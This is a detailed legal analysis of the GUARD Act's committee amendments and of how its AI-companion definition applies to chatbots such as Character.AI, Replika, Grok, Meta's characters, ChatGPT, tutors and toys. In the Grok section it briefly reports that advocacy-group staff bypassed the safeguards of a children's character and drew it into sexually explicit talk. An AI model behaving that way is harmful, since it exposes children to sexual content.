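The introduced text covered any chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct. If a company's testers posed as teenagers in 10,000 conversations and the chatbot asked for a description of a sexual act in three of them, the company would know of a risk. Releasing the chatbot could then have been a crime, even if it never said anything similar to a real child.

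Under the reported text, prosecutors would have to show that the chatbot actually engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates it to them erotically, or gives them certain erotic material. A remote possibility of harm would no longer be enough. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that saw three failures in 10,000 test conversations and did nothing might still be reckless, because that rate could mean thousands of failures for a popular service.

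Roll Call reported that the amendment "softened" this offense. That is true of the required risk, but the amendment also changed the conduct the offense covers. The introduced text covered what a chatbot led minors to do, while the reported text covers what it does with them or gives them. A chatbot that narrates an explicit scene to a 12-year-old who says nothing fits the new wording more easily than the old.

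The change may also leave a gap. The introduced text expressly covered chatbots that induce minors to create or send sexual images, but the reported text does not. Persuading a child to pose might still count as engaging the child in sexually explicit conduct, but persuading a child to forward an existing picture is harder to fit into the new wording.

The amendment added the word "erotically", which should protect health information. A chatbot that explains contraception to a 15-year-old describes sex, but not erotically. The bill as introduced might have covered even a clinic's chatbot that asked a teenager about recent sexual activity, because the chatbot would be inviting a minor to describe sexual conduct.

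The offense about suicide and violence changed in four ways:

- It now protects only minors. The introduced text would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that encouraged a 40-year-old to kill himself, and the reported text would not.
- "Encourages" and "promotes" became "solicits" and "induces", while "coerces" stayed. A chatbot that argues in general terms for a right to assisted dying might promote suicide without soliciting anyone to commit it.
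- The violence must be "unlawful", which should exclude advice on self-defense.
- The list now includes homicide. Killing is already a form of physical violence, but the separate word may cover a plan to kill someone next month, which would not meet the requirement that violence be "imminent".

The introduced text also applied both offenses to anyone who designed or developed the chatbot. The reported text applies them only to those who make it publicly available, so an engineer who worked on a chatbot that someone else released would no longer risk prosecution under these provisions. The offenses omit the words "to end consumers", which appear in the ban, so a company that publishes a chatbot for other developers might escape the ban but not the criminal provisions.

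### What still applies to every chatbot

The amendment kept the disclosure rules for ordinary chatbots. A general-purpose assistant would still have to give both notices, and its maker would have to prevent it from posing as a human or a licensed professional.

The amendment reduced the frequency of only the notice telling users that the chatbot is an AI. In a four-hour conversation, the introduced text would have required this notice at the start and every half hour after that, while the reported text requires it once. Under the reported text, only the notice about professional services must recur, although Duball describes both notices as appearing before and during conversations.

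This change may matter most for companion chatbots. The bill doesn't define when a conversation begins, so if a user returns to the same chat with a character every evening, a company could argue that it is all one conversation and that one notice on the first evening is enough. The old 30-minute rule would have made that argument much less useful.

For a chatbot that is clearly not a companion, the amendment removes the most expensive duties but raises the maximum penalty for violating the others. A travel company with a general-purpose chatbot would not have to check ages, but it could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for leaving out a notice, up from $100,000 in the bill as introduced.

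### Age checks, investigations and regulations

The amendment gives more choice to companies that still have to check ages. The introduced text named only government identification and covered other methods in a general clause. The reported text adds age information held by banks, operating systems and app stores, if it comes from verified identification.

The introduced text also required a company to put every user through every age-verification method it used. The amendment removed that rule, so a company can accept a driver's license from one person and an app-store record from another. The introduced text referred to collecting "age data", but the amended text requires a company to establish only that a user is an adult. A company could therefore accept confirmation that someone is over 18 without learning their exact age.

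Other changes make the bill stricter. Companies must periodically "re-verify" users, whereas the introduced text required them to "review" verified accounts. Outside firms that perform the checks must follow the same data-security rules as the companies that hire them. Companies may not hire firms based in or closely affiliated with a "covered nation", a term that federal defense law applies to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

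The introduced text let the Attorney General issue subpoenas, or orders to produce documents or testimony, during an investigation. The reported text omits this power. Government lawyers could still demand documents after filing a civil suit, and grand juries could still issue subpoenas in criminal cases.

The amendment could make it harder to decide whether to file a civil suit. Its new definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, and the best evidence of that is in the company's conversation records, but the amendment also removed the bill's means of obtaining those records before a suit.

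The Attorney General could still issue regulations to carry out the bill, but those regulations could not cover the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond the bill's own duties and offenses. This would prevent a future administration from using a law about children and chatbots to regulate AI more generally.

State attorneys general could still sue over the ban, the age checks and the notices, but only for an injunction (a court order to stop or correct a violation). Neither version of the bill allows states to collect the $250,000 fines, although EFF wrote after the markup that both federal and state officials would enforce them.

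The severability clause is new. If a court found one part of the law unconstitutional, the rest would remain in force, so the notices could survive a decision against the ban. Courts often uphold the rest of a statute without such a clause, but the clause makes Congress's intention clearer.

Neither the introduced bill nor the amended version overrides state laws. The provision on this is word for word the same in both, although ITIF criticizes it as a feature of the newly amended version. ITIF also criticizes the bill for not letting parents consent on a child's behalf, which neither version allows.

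### What the critics said before and after the markup

Soon after the bill was introduced, EFF argued that its definitions could cover ChatGPT, research tools such as Perplexity, and customer service chatbots. It also objected that users misclassified by an age check would have no right of appeal, and the amendment didn't add one.

In April, just before the markup, EFF argued that everyday chatbot replies could count as facilitating interpersonal interaction. Its examples were a homework helper that says "good question" before explaining a problem and a shop's chatbot that apologizes to an annoyed customer. EFF predicted that companies facing large fines and vague terms would block teenagers altogether, so a student could lose help with algebra and a teenager returning a purchase could lose access to the shop's chat.

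EFF objected to universal age checks, which the bill as introduced required. It also warned that students would be blocked from homework tools. The introduced text did not bar minors from homework tools that were not companions, so this warning was a prediction of how cautious companies would be. The phrase "encourage or facilitate" made that prediction plausible.

NetChoice (2026) went further in a letter to the committee a week before the vote, calling the bill "a wholesale ban on AI use for under-18's". That was wrong even for the introduced text, which barred minors only from AI companions. The letter also described the bill as a ban on speech about legal, medical, financial and psychological matters. Both versions require a notice and forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals, but neither stops them from discussing those subjects.

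The letter warned that Americans of all ages would have to hand over personal information to visit websites with chat features, such as those of a fast food restaurant or an airline, even if they never used the chat. The introduced text required accounts only from people who accessed the chatbot, so a company could have put the age check in front of the chat window and left the rest of the site open. A chatbot that could discuss only the menu might also have qualified for the exception for narrow tools. Under the reported text, neither business would need to check ages unless its chatbot was a companion.

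In its letter on the introduced bill, NetChoice objected that liability would depend on a chatbot's tone and style and on the emotional connection users perceived. That objection fits the amended bill better, because the test in the reported text is directly whether responses suggest affection or attachment, while the test in the introduced text was what the makers had designed.

On the day of the markup, NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* objected that companies would have to verify users' identities again each time they used the service. Neither version requires this. Both call for periodic checks without setting an interval. However, the change from "review" to "re-verify" makes repeated requests for documents more likely.

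EFF's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), written after the markup, accepts that "Congress did improve this bill" and that the committee addressed some of EFF's broadest concerns, but it still objects to the bill on speech, privacy and security grounds. The article credits the new companion definition as a recognition of the problem with search engines. Most of the relief for search engines comes from the narrower scope of the age checks, however, since the committee barely changed the definition of an AI chatbot.

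EFF's remaining objections include the bill's effect on families. It gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller with a lasting character for a young child, and warns that the family could face intrusive age checks. The bill is stricter than that example suggests, because if the storyteller is an AI companion, proving the parent's age would not entitle the child to use it.

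### Where the introduced text survives

The House bill, H.R. 8623, still follows the introduced text, including its design test and its age checks for every AI chatbot. It sets both criminal fines and civil penalties at $100,000. It also keeps the 30-minute notice, the risk-based sexual-content crime, and the Attorney General's subpoena power, and it has no severability clause.

The House bill probably differs from the amended Senate bill because it was drafted earlier. Moore's draft is time-stamped 28 April, two days before the Senate committee adopted its amendment, so the House text doesn't show that Moore and Foushee considered the amendment and rejected it. EFF's April objection to age checks for every chatbot still applies to their bill.

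News reports also repeated parts of the introduced text. An early version of Mollenkamp's Roll Call story, *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, reported that AI chatbot providers in general would have to verify ages and that the bill would criminalize chatbots that "might" encourage minors. The updated version corrected both points but kept a sentence saying that chatbot providers would have to check ages by government identification or another commercially reasonable method, without limiting that duty to companion chatbots.

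## Products sold as companions or characters

The reported text is easiest to apply to products whose makers offer a character or a relationship. Character.AI, Replika, Grok's companions and Meta's AI characters all fall under the ban at least in part, but their current rules for minors differ. Replika admits only adults, Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to minors, Meta has suspended teenagers' access to its characters, and Grok accepts users aged 13 and over.

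### Character.AI

On Character.AI, users create characters and talk to them. The characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, explains that each character has its own personality and can remember facts that the user chooses. Users can also speak to characters in a voice mode. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, concluded that the company designs its characters to create emotional bonds, and that the characters may claim to be real despite disclaimers.

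Open-ended chat with these characters fits the persona alternative, B, almost perfectly, because the persona persists, presents itself as a fictional character and can keep up a relationship for months. An imitation of Musk is slightly harder to classify because Musk is real, but a court could treat it as a fictional version of a real person or as a social entity. Characters that form emotional bonds will often also meet A1 (affection) or A2 (emotional disclosures).

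On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. The company was facing several lawsuits over harm to children. Fortune (2025) reported that it first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, planned to reduce that limit gradually, and announced a new age-verification system. The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

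Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with Stories, a form of interactive fiction it launched on 25 November (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Minors also kept the tools for making videos and "streams" with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. They can therefore still have accounts. The company's privacy policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, sets the minimum age at 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom.

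Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It has since chosen the company Smirks and Pangs to buy its app, brand and models, and a court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The sale will exclude the accounts of users under 18, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports about 21 million US accounts, including more than 2 million belonging to minors.

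The GUARD Act would stop any owner from reopening the chats to minors. The sale terms exclude minors' existing accounts, but that alone doesn't prevent the buyer from accepting new accounts from minors or changing the chat policy. The bill would also affect adults much more than Character.AI's own rule does. Based on the reported figures, up to 19 million US accounts would stay frozen until their holders passed an age check.

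The ban might also cover reading characters' opening messages. Minors can't chat with characters on the site, but they can still read these messages, some of which contain disturbing scenarios, according to Internet Matters, a British online safety organization. The U.S. Senate's text bars minors from "accessing or using" a companion, and reading its opening message is arguably access. The company could answer that a message someone wrote in advance is not an AI chatbot.

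### Replika

Replika offers each user a personal companion that learns from their conversations. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Replika keeps the companion's memories, diary and customization for as long as the account exists. The company may ask new users about their relationships and what is on their minds. Users can send voice messages, make video calls and pay to change the relationship status to "Romantic Partner", according to Vodafone's guide to the app.

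Replika is probably the clearest AI companion of all because it meets all three alternatives:

- A romantic partner that remembers its user shows persistent affection (A1).
- The company's opening questions invite emotional disclosures (A2), and its policy acknowledges that conversations with a companion may lead people to share sensitive information.
- The companion has a lasting identity, and a product sold as a companion presents itself as a social entity even on a narrow reading of that phrase (B).

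Replika asks for a birth date, refuses to register anyone under 18 and deletes the accounts of minors it discovers. It may also require a selfie or an identity document, but only where the law mandates an age check or the company doubts a user's stated age.

The ban would change nothing for a 16-year-old who enters her real birth date. If she enters a false one, she currently faces an age check only if something makes the company suspicious. The GUARD Act would require a check for her and every adult user, even if the company's terms already ban minors.

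### Grok's companions

Grok, a general-purpose assistant from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXSI), also has companions in its app. Common Sense Media's risk assessment *Grok and @grok on X* (January 2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". Common Sense Media described the companions as persistent characters with their own personalities and avatars, and found that xAI had explicitly designed some for romantic or sexual interaction.

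One of them, Ani, reportedly follows instructions to act "crazy in love" and "extremely jealous". The claim comes from social media posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot*, so it is weak evidence of how the company programmed the character. If it is accurate, Ani meets A1. Either way, Ani meets B because it is a lasting character that simulates a romance.

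SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, set a minimum age of 13 for the whole service and require users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. Common Sense Media found that Grok required only a self-reported birth date and did not enforce the permission rule.

The ban would therefore change more for teenagers who use Grok than for those who use the other three companies' products, because a parent's permission would no longer be enough. The company's terms also allow people to use parts of the service without logging in, whereas the bill would require everyone who uses a companion to have an account and go through an age check.

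If a court treated the companions as separate from the rest of the app, teenagers could keep using the assistant. The company would still have to check Grok's "romantic" and "therapist" modes, which change how it talks, as well as the named characters. A romantic mode could meet A1 by expressing affection, and a therapist mode could meet A2 by drawing out emotional disclosures.

The bill has no exception for characters made for children. NCOSE's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* reports that the anti-exploitation group's staff bypassed the safeguards of one such character, Grok's Good Rudi, and drew it into sexually explicit conversation. Even a safe version of Good Rudi would be off-limits to children if it simulated a lasting friendship with them, though a version that only told stories would be much harder to classify as a companion.

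### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers AI characters in its apps alongside a general-purpose assistant, Meta AI. On 17 October 2025, Meta executives Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with characters, block individual characters and see which topics came up. At the time, teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta had already promised to keep its chatbots from having simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

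On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta announced that over the following weeks it would cut off teenagers' access worldwide to all existing characters until it had built a new version. This pause applies to anyone who has given a teenager's birth date and to people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software identifies as likely teenagers. Teenagers can still use the assistant. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app in October 2026, letting parents see the topics of the past seven days but not the conversations.

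Some of Meta's characters fit the definition better than others. One that acts as a user's girlfriend or close friend meets B and probably A1. A soccer coach has a persistent persona, but it doesn't simulate a relationship if it only explains tactics and doesn't act as if it knows the user. The characters that teenagers could use before the pause were closer to the coach, so the ban might not have covered some of them.

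Meta has said the pause is temporary and plans to apply its parental controls to the new characters. The GUARD Act would prevent teenagers from returning to any character that is an AI companion, even if their parents approved.

The bill would also change which users have to prove their age. Meta looks for teenagers among users who say they are adults, and it expanded this detection in November 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*). Under the bill, Meta would have to verify that every user is an adult before letting them use its AI companions.

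### Fiction in which nobody is a friend

The definition is harder to apply to Character.AI's Stories. A user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or lets the software generate one, and then makes choices, according to *Character.AI debuts choose-your-own-adventure Stories for teens amid ongoing scrutiny* (2025). Writing a premise is probably open-ended input, though picking from set choices is not. If the software also composes the scenes as it goes, Stories is probably an AI chatbot.

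It is probably not an AI companion, however, because the bill's definition requires a simulated relationship or emotional interaction "with the user". If a teenager directs a story about two detectives who fall in love, the relationship is between the detectives, and the teenager is more like an author.

This changes if the user plays a part. On Chai, an app with a minimum age of 18, a character sends an opening message and the AI continues the story from the user's replies, according to eSafety's *Chai AI*. Suppose a 16-year-old plays a thief in a similar app, and the chatbot plays an inspector who pursues her for forty sessions. The inspector remembers her tricks and threatens her, but never treats her as a friend.

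The app could still be an AI companion, because the bill refers to an "interpersonal relationship", which includes rivals as well as friends. The company could argue that the inspector has a relationship with the thief and not with the girl who plays her. That argument has some merit, since playing a villain's victim is different from having an enemy. But a user who asks a chatbot to be her boyfriend may be playing a part too, and the bill expressly includes chatbots that present themselves as fictional characters. A court would probably be reluctant to accept a defense that could exempt most romantic role-play.

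A game with an impersonal narrator is less likely to fall under the ban. If the software describes castles and guards but no character maintains a relationship with the player, the game doesn't simulate a sustained relationship. It could still simulate emotional interaction in a particular scene, so the uncertainty about the word "sustained" would remain.

### Characters that users build

Character.AI's community guidelines refer to hundreds of millions of user-created characters, according to ConductAtlas. The bill's definition doesn't depend on who wrote a character, so a platform can't avoid the ban on the grounds that users wrote its characters. It is less clear whether the platform could assess each character separately.

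Assessing each character separately would let minors keep a grammar coach but not a simulated boyfriend. The legal arguments are the same as for an app with a separate character mode, but the sorting would be difficult in practice because a platform would have to classify millions of characters, and a grammar coach could become a confidant if a student kept telling it about her problems.

Character.AI and Meta both tried giving minors a narrower selection of characters before taking broader measures. A company facing penalties under the GUARD Act would probably also prefer to close its whole character service to minors.

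The bill covers any person who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers. If a 17-year-old writes a pirate's personality and publishes it on a platform, the better reading is that only the platform is a covered entity. The platform provides the software that talks to people, while the teenager has supplied a description and has no power to freeze accounts or check ages. The bill could still be read to cover her, because she arguably makes a chatbot available by publishing the character. If she put the pirate on her own website and connected it to a commercial language model, she would probably be a covered entity, because she would control access to the chatbot.

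### When one company supplies the model and another the app

Replika's companions use language models from outside suppliers. Luka, which makes Replika, runs the app and the user accounts, and its contracts allow the suppliers to use conversation data only to provide their service. Luka is therefore the covered entity, and the suppliers probably have no duty to check the ages of Replika's users.

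A model supplier can be a covered entity because of its own products without being responsible for its customers' products. SpaceXSI offers Grok to the public and has separate terms for developers who use its models. The ban applies only to companions made publicly available "by the covered entity", so a developer who builds a companion app on one of those models, not SpaceXSI, would have to keep minors out of it.

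Responsibility is less clear when two companies present a chatbot to the public. SpaceXSI's consumer terms don't apply to Grok on the social network X, where users must accept X's terms instead. X clearly makes the chatbot available there, but SpaceXSI may do so as well, and the definition doesn't limit the role to one company.

App stores also help make chatbots available. But the bill lets a covered entity rely on the age information in a user's app-store account, which suggests that the drafters saw the store and the covered entity as different businesses.

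The Character.AI sale would divide the company's technology in a similar way. Disney is buying a license to some of it for $20 million, but not the consumer app. The license alone wouldn't make Disney a covered entity, but releasing a chatbot built with the technology would. Smirks and Pangs would take on the Act's duties when it began running the existing platform.

How confidently each product can be classified depends mainly on how clearly it simulates a relationship with the user:

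| Product | Alternative met | Confidence that it is an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | A1, A2 and B | Very high |
| Character.AI, open-ended chat | B, often A1 or A2 | Very high |
| Grok's romantic companions | B, probably A1 | Very high |
| Meta AI characters that act as friends or partners | B, probably A1 | High |
| Role-play with a lasting character who is not a friend | B | Moderate |
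| Meta AI characters that only discuss a subject | B, but probably no simulated relationship | Low |
| Character.AI's Stories | Possibly B, but probably no relationship with the user | Low |

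## General assistants, tutors, toys, games and customer service bots

Teenagers also use many chatbots that nobody sells as companions or characters. Whether the ban covers these often depends on how a court reads the definition of an AI companion. If the court reads it narrowly, an emotional interaction has to be sustained, and an occasional lapse doesn't make a product a companion. A broader reading would count even a short emotional exchange, and a company with millions of users can expect those every day.

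### ChatGPT

A case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would probably begin with A2 (emotional disclosures), since users tell the assistant about their feelings and it answers sympathetically. Its memory could help show that the interaction lasts. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail. If a girl writes about her breakup on Monday and opens a new chat on Thursday to say she can't concentrate, the assistant may connect the two.

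Users can also change the assistant's manner by choosing a personality called Friendly, which OpenAI describes as usually reflective and conversational. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a separate setting that makes replies "more sincere and kind". OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends treating ChatGPT "less like a search box and more like a collaborator". Government lawyers could quote that line to argue that the assistant holds itself out as a social entity, as B (persona) requires. They could add that people have interpersonal relationships with colleagues as well as friends.

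OpenAI could answer that none of this simulates a relationship. The guide suggests using memory for a person's job, regular projects and preferences, and a dentist's computer also stores facts about patients without simulating a relationship with them. The personalities are mostly a matter of tone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has chosen Friendly asks for code to calculate shipping costs and gets working code without the chattiness. A saved preference for serious answers can override the personality. A manner that users can switch off is hard to describe as a persistent identity, although the name ChatGPT stays the same.

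The committee's changes also help OpenAI, since the amendment would have achieved little if memory and sympathy were enough to bring back age checks for most popular assistants. The revised findings also support its position because they refer only to companions. Shutting every American teenager out of ChatGPT would be a major change, and courts are reluctant to read such a change into a vague phrase. The Supreme Court wrote in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes".

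Hawley's assurance that the bill doesn't ban chatbots altogether is weaker evidence, because it would be true even if ChatGPT counted as a companion. Minors could still use other chatbots. The bill's purpose doesn't clearly favor OpenAI either. The Fulcrum noted that ChatGPT has also been accused of influencing children to harm themselves, and a judge who reads the bill as a response to such cases may see little reason to leave ChatGPT out.

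The GUARD Act also has no exemption that would settle whether it covers general-purpose assistants. Chatbot bills in several states have included an exemption for web applications that could free Meta and Google from the rules, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies have been trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. Without such an exemption, a general-purpose assistant falls outside the GUARD Act's ban only if its behavior doesn't fit the definition of an AI companion.

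ChatGPT with its ordinary settings is probably an AI companion on the broad reading and probably not on the narrow one, which fits the text somewhat better. Much of the argument about the bill's downsides depends on which reading is right. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a group that opposed the bill, told The Fulcrum that a generation without access to such tools would not have the skills to use them. Under the reported text, that is a serious risk only if the definition includes general-purpose assistants.

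### Features that push an assistant over the line

Remembering a student's exam date does little to make ChatGPT a companion. The case for calling it one is much stronger if it remembers that she is afraid of her father and asks about him the next day, because the memory then supports an emotional interaction that continues from day to day.

A role can have the same effect. ChatGPT's custom instructions apply to every new conversation until the user changes them, so a boy who writes "you are my older brother, and you worry about me" creates a persona that persists. The replies may also suggest attachment. He would get much the same result from a Gem, a customized version of Google's Gemini that keeps its instructions.

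ChatGPT can also get in touch without waiting for a question, as friends do. Under the August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users can set up three active tasks that run as often as once a day. A user could have ChatGPT ask every evening how she is feeling.

Voice and warmth matter less. Subscribers to the Plus plan can talk to ChatGPT's live voice for up to three hours a day, and those on the most expensive plan have no limit, but even a three-hour conversation can be entirely about chemistry. A warm tone may also be simple politeness, unless the chatbot starts to say that it missed the user or needs her.

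OpenAI has tried to limit some of these behaviors for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles under which ChatGPT should take extra care with romantic role-play and encourage offline relationships when users are aged 13 to 17. The company also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions.

These measures make A1 (affection) and B less likely, but they don't remove A2. A chatbot that listens to a frightened teenager, answers kindly and suggests calling an aunt follows the principles, but it also takes part in an interaction that involves an emotional disclosure. The bill has no exception for supportive replies, so on the broad reading, good safety behavior could help qualify an assistant as a companion.

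### Gemini, Claude and Snapchat's My AI

Gemini raises nearly the same questions as ChatGPT. In 2025, Google began opening it to children under 13 whose parents allow it through Family Link parental controls. If Gemini counted as an AI companion under the Act, those children could not use it even with permission.

Claude, made by Anthropic, has a more deliberately designed character than most assistants. In RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, mentions Claude's internal "constitution" and notes that Grok is loosely modeled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He uses both to show that a chatbot's manner reflects its maker's editorial choices. The same examples could hurt the makers under B, because a company that has written a character for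 its assistant can't easily deny that the assistant has a persistent identity. But a persistent identity alone would not make the assistant a companion.

Anthropic's rules have long required Claude's users to be at least 18, so the ban would change little for teenagers who obey them. It would affect adults more, because Anthropic would have to freeze their accounts until they proved their age.

My AI is the general-purpose assistant most likely to count as a companion. It is a chatbot in Snapchat, a messaging app open to users aged 13 and over, and it appears in the same list as conversations with friends. When Snap released it to all users in 2023, they could rename it and design its cartoon avatar. A teenager who has named it and messages it alongside classmates has good reason to see it as a participant in social life, which is what "social entity" means even on a narrow reading. The findings'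 reference to social media platforms also supports this view.

The ban covers My AI only if it simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. Suggesting restaurants and settling arguments about football doesn't meet that test. If My AI asks how the football match went and sympathizes over the defeat, Snap has a much weaker defense than OpenAI, because Snapchat already presents the chatbot as a contact.

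### School tutors

K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, reported that Hawley told the committee the bill would not affect schools' use of chatbots for education. The bill text reported by the committee contains no such exemption, though K-12 Dive noted that new laws in Washington and Oregon do. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026) counts programs that exist for "primarily educational purposes, including tutoring" as companion chatbots. The GUARD Act doesn't mention tutoring, so whether it covers a tutoring chatbot depends on its general definition.

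Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, helps students work toward answers in many school subjects. The exception for narrow tools probably doesn't apply to it, because it can discuss topics as varied as fractions, the French Revolution and a student's essay. A chatbot that could only do algebra would have a better claim to the exception.

The simulation requirement therefore keeps Khanmigo outside the ban. Explaining fractions or telling a student "well done" does not simulate a relationship. Khanmigo has also let students question simulated characters, including the fictional Jay Gatsby, but a student who interviews Gatsby once for an English assignment has no sustained relationship with him. On the broad reading, Khan Academy would have to worry about students who tell the tutor they feel stupid or dread going to school.

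Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that tutors with a persona could fall into a "gray area". Suppose a publisher makes a tutor called Professor Owl that greets a ten-year-old by name each afternoon, recalls last week's mistakes and says it is proud of her. The owl is a persistent fictional character, and teacher and pupil have an interpersonal relationship that lasts a school year. Professor Owl could therefore be a companion even on the narrow reading. The publisher could argue that the owl only tracks the girl's progress, but the messages saying it is proud of her would make that argument difficult.

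The maker of a tutor that a school district provides can also rely on the words "end consumers". That defense wouldn't work for a version that parents can buy directly, as they have been able to do with Khanmigo.

### Mental-health chatbots

In the app Wysa, a cartoon penguin talks users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Wysa originally chose its replies from material its staff had written. A version that still chose all its replies this way would not be an AI chatbot under the GUARD Act.

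That defense no longer applies once a language model composes any of the replies. The exception for narrow tools would help little, because a conversation about anxiety can turn to school, money, parents or religion. Users make emotional disclosures because the app invites them to, and they may return for weeks. The penguin also gives the app a lasting character. A generative version of Wysa is therefore probably a companion on both readings.

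The best argument for the maker of an app that guides users through breathing exercises is that this is instruction, which doesn't simulate an emotional interaction. That could work for an app that asks for a mood score and then starts a timer, but it is much less convincing for one that asks what happened and responds to the answer.

A chatbot that does provide psychological services would have to give a false notice about professional services, or its maker would have to argue that the service comes from the clinicians behind it.

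Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, has since made a separate proposal on children's use of AI for therapy, which Arcand (2026) covered in July in *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist*. His proposal doesn't show that the GUARD Act excludes therapy, because one senator's later proposal is poor evidence of what a committee meant in April.

### Talking toys and the deployed parent's storyteller

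Grem, a plush alien from the toy company Curio, holds spoken conversations with young children. The bill regulates services and software, which includes the AI chatbot that composes Grem's replies but not the stuffed animal itself. Grem has a fixed name and presents itself as a fictional character, so it meets B. If it also acts as the child's friend from day to day, it is a companion on either reading.

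The ban would affect such a toy more severely than any other product here, because a friendly alien toy for five-year-olds would lose nearly all its intended users, while ChatGPT would keep its adult users. A parent couldn't restore the child's access by verifying their own age. A doll that only plays recorded phrases would remain legal.

Whether the deployed parent's storyteller in EFF's example counts as an AI companion under the bill depends on how it behaves. It qualifies if it calls itself Grandpa Bear, remembers what frightened the girl last night and tells her it looked forward to seeing her. It probably doesn't if it is an unnamed narrator that makes up a new story about a dragon each evening, since neither the narrator nor the dragon has a relationship with her.

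The parent could also ask the software to imitate his own voice and manner. That version is closer to a companion, because it would simulate the child's existing relationship with her father. The law would apply to the company whose service he used, but not to him, because he hasn't made anything publicly available.

EFF also describes an isolated teenager who uses a chatbot to practice social interaction. The definition doesn't obviously cover a program that lets the teenager rehearse one difficult conversation, such as asking a classmate to lunch, and doesn't store it. A chatbot that remembers the teenager and later asks how lunch went is much more likely to count as a companion, though the teenager may also find it more useful.

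### Characters inside video games

Most video-game characters speak scripted lines, so they aren't AI chatbots. *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game, also has characters that use AI to answer whatever a player types, and players can befriend some of them.

An AI shopkeeper in a game who talks only about swords and the local bandits may fall under the GUARD Act's exception for narrow tools. The game's maker would have to show that players can't draw the shopkeeper into talking about their homework or their parents. California's 2025 companion chatbot law specifically exempts game characters with limits like these, but the GUARD Act has only its general exception.

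If the exception does not apply, the outcome depends on the words "with the user", as it does for role-play apps. Under the narrow reading, a game character who befriends a 14-year-old boy's swordsman may have no relationship with the boy himself. That argument is weaker if the character remembers conversations across many sessions, and it fails if the character starts asking the boy about his real life. Under the broad reading, the game's friendly characters are probably companions.

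The maker could still let minors play the game by giving them a version in which the same characters speak scripted dialogue. The swords, bandits and story could stay the same.

### Voice assistants

The older version of Amazon's Alexa answered many requests with prepared responses. Alexa+, introduced in 2025, uses language models to hold longer conversations, so it is an AI chatbot. Alexa has had the same name for years and speaks aloud in people's kitchens, which makes it seem more like a social entity than a text chatbot does.

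Setting a timer or reading out the weather doesn't simulate a relationship. On the narrow reading, Alexa+ is probably not a companion unless Amazon gives it a personality that seeks the user's affection. On the broad reading, it faces the same problem as ChatGPT, because some people will tell it they feel lonely and it will answer.

Compliance would be especially difficult on shared devices. The bill requires "each individual accessing an AI companion" to have an account. If Alexa+ counted as a companion, a parent couldn't verify their age once for the whole household. Guests would need their own accounts before they could ask it for the news, and Amazon would need some way to stop minors from talking to it at all.

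### Customer service bots

Fin is a customer service chatbot, originally from the software company Intercom, that businesses put on their own websites. If a clothing shop's version can discuss only orders and returns, the exception for narrow tools applies, and the shop doesn't have to consider the companion definition, however sympathetic Fin sounds.

EFF doesn't mention this exception when it warns about empathetic service bots. It also quotes only part of the companion definition, omitting the second half of B, and doesn't apply the simulation requirement to the service bot.

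A harder example is a 17-year-old who tells an airline's chatbot that her father has died and that she needs to cancel their trip. Her message is clearly an emotional disclosure, and a decent reply would express sympathy before explaining the refund. If the chatbot can also chat about films and give advice on grief, it loses the exception, and on the broad reading it could then count as an AI companion.

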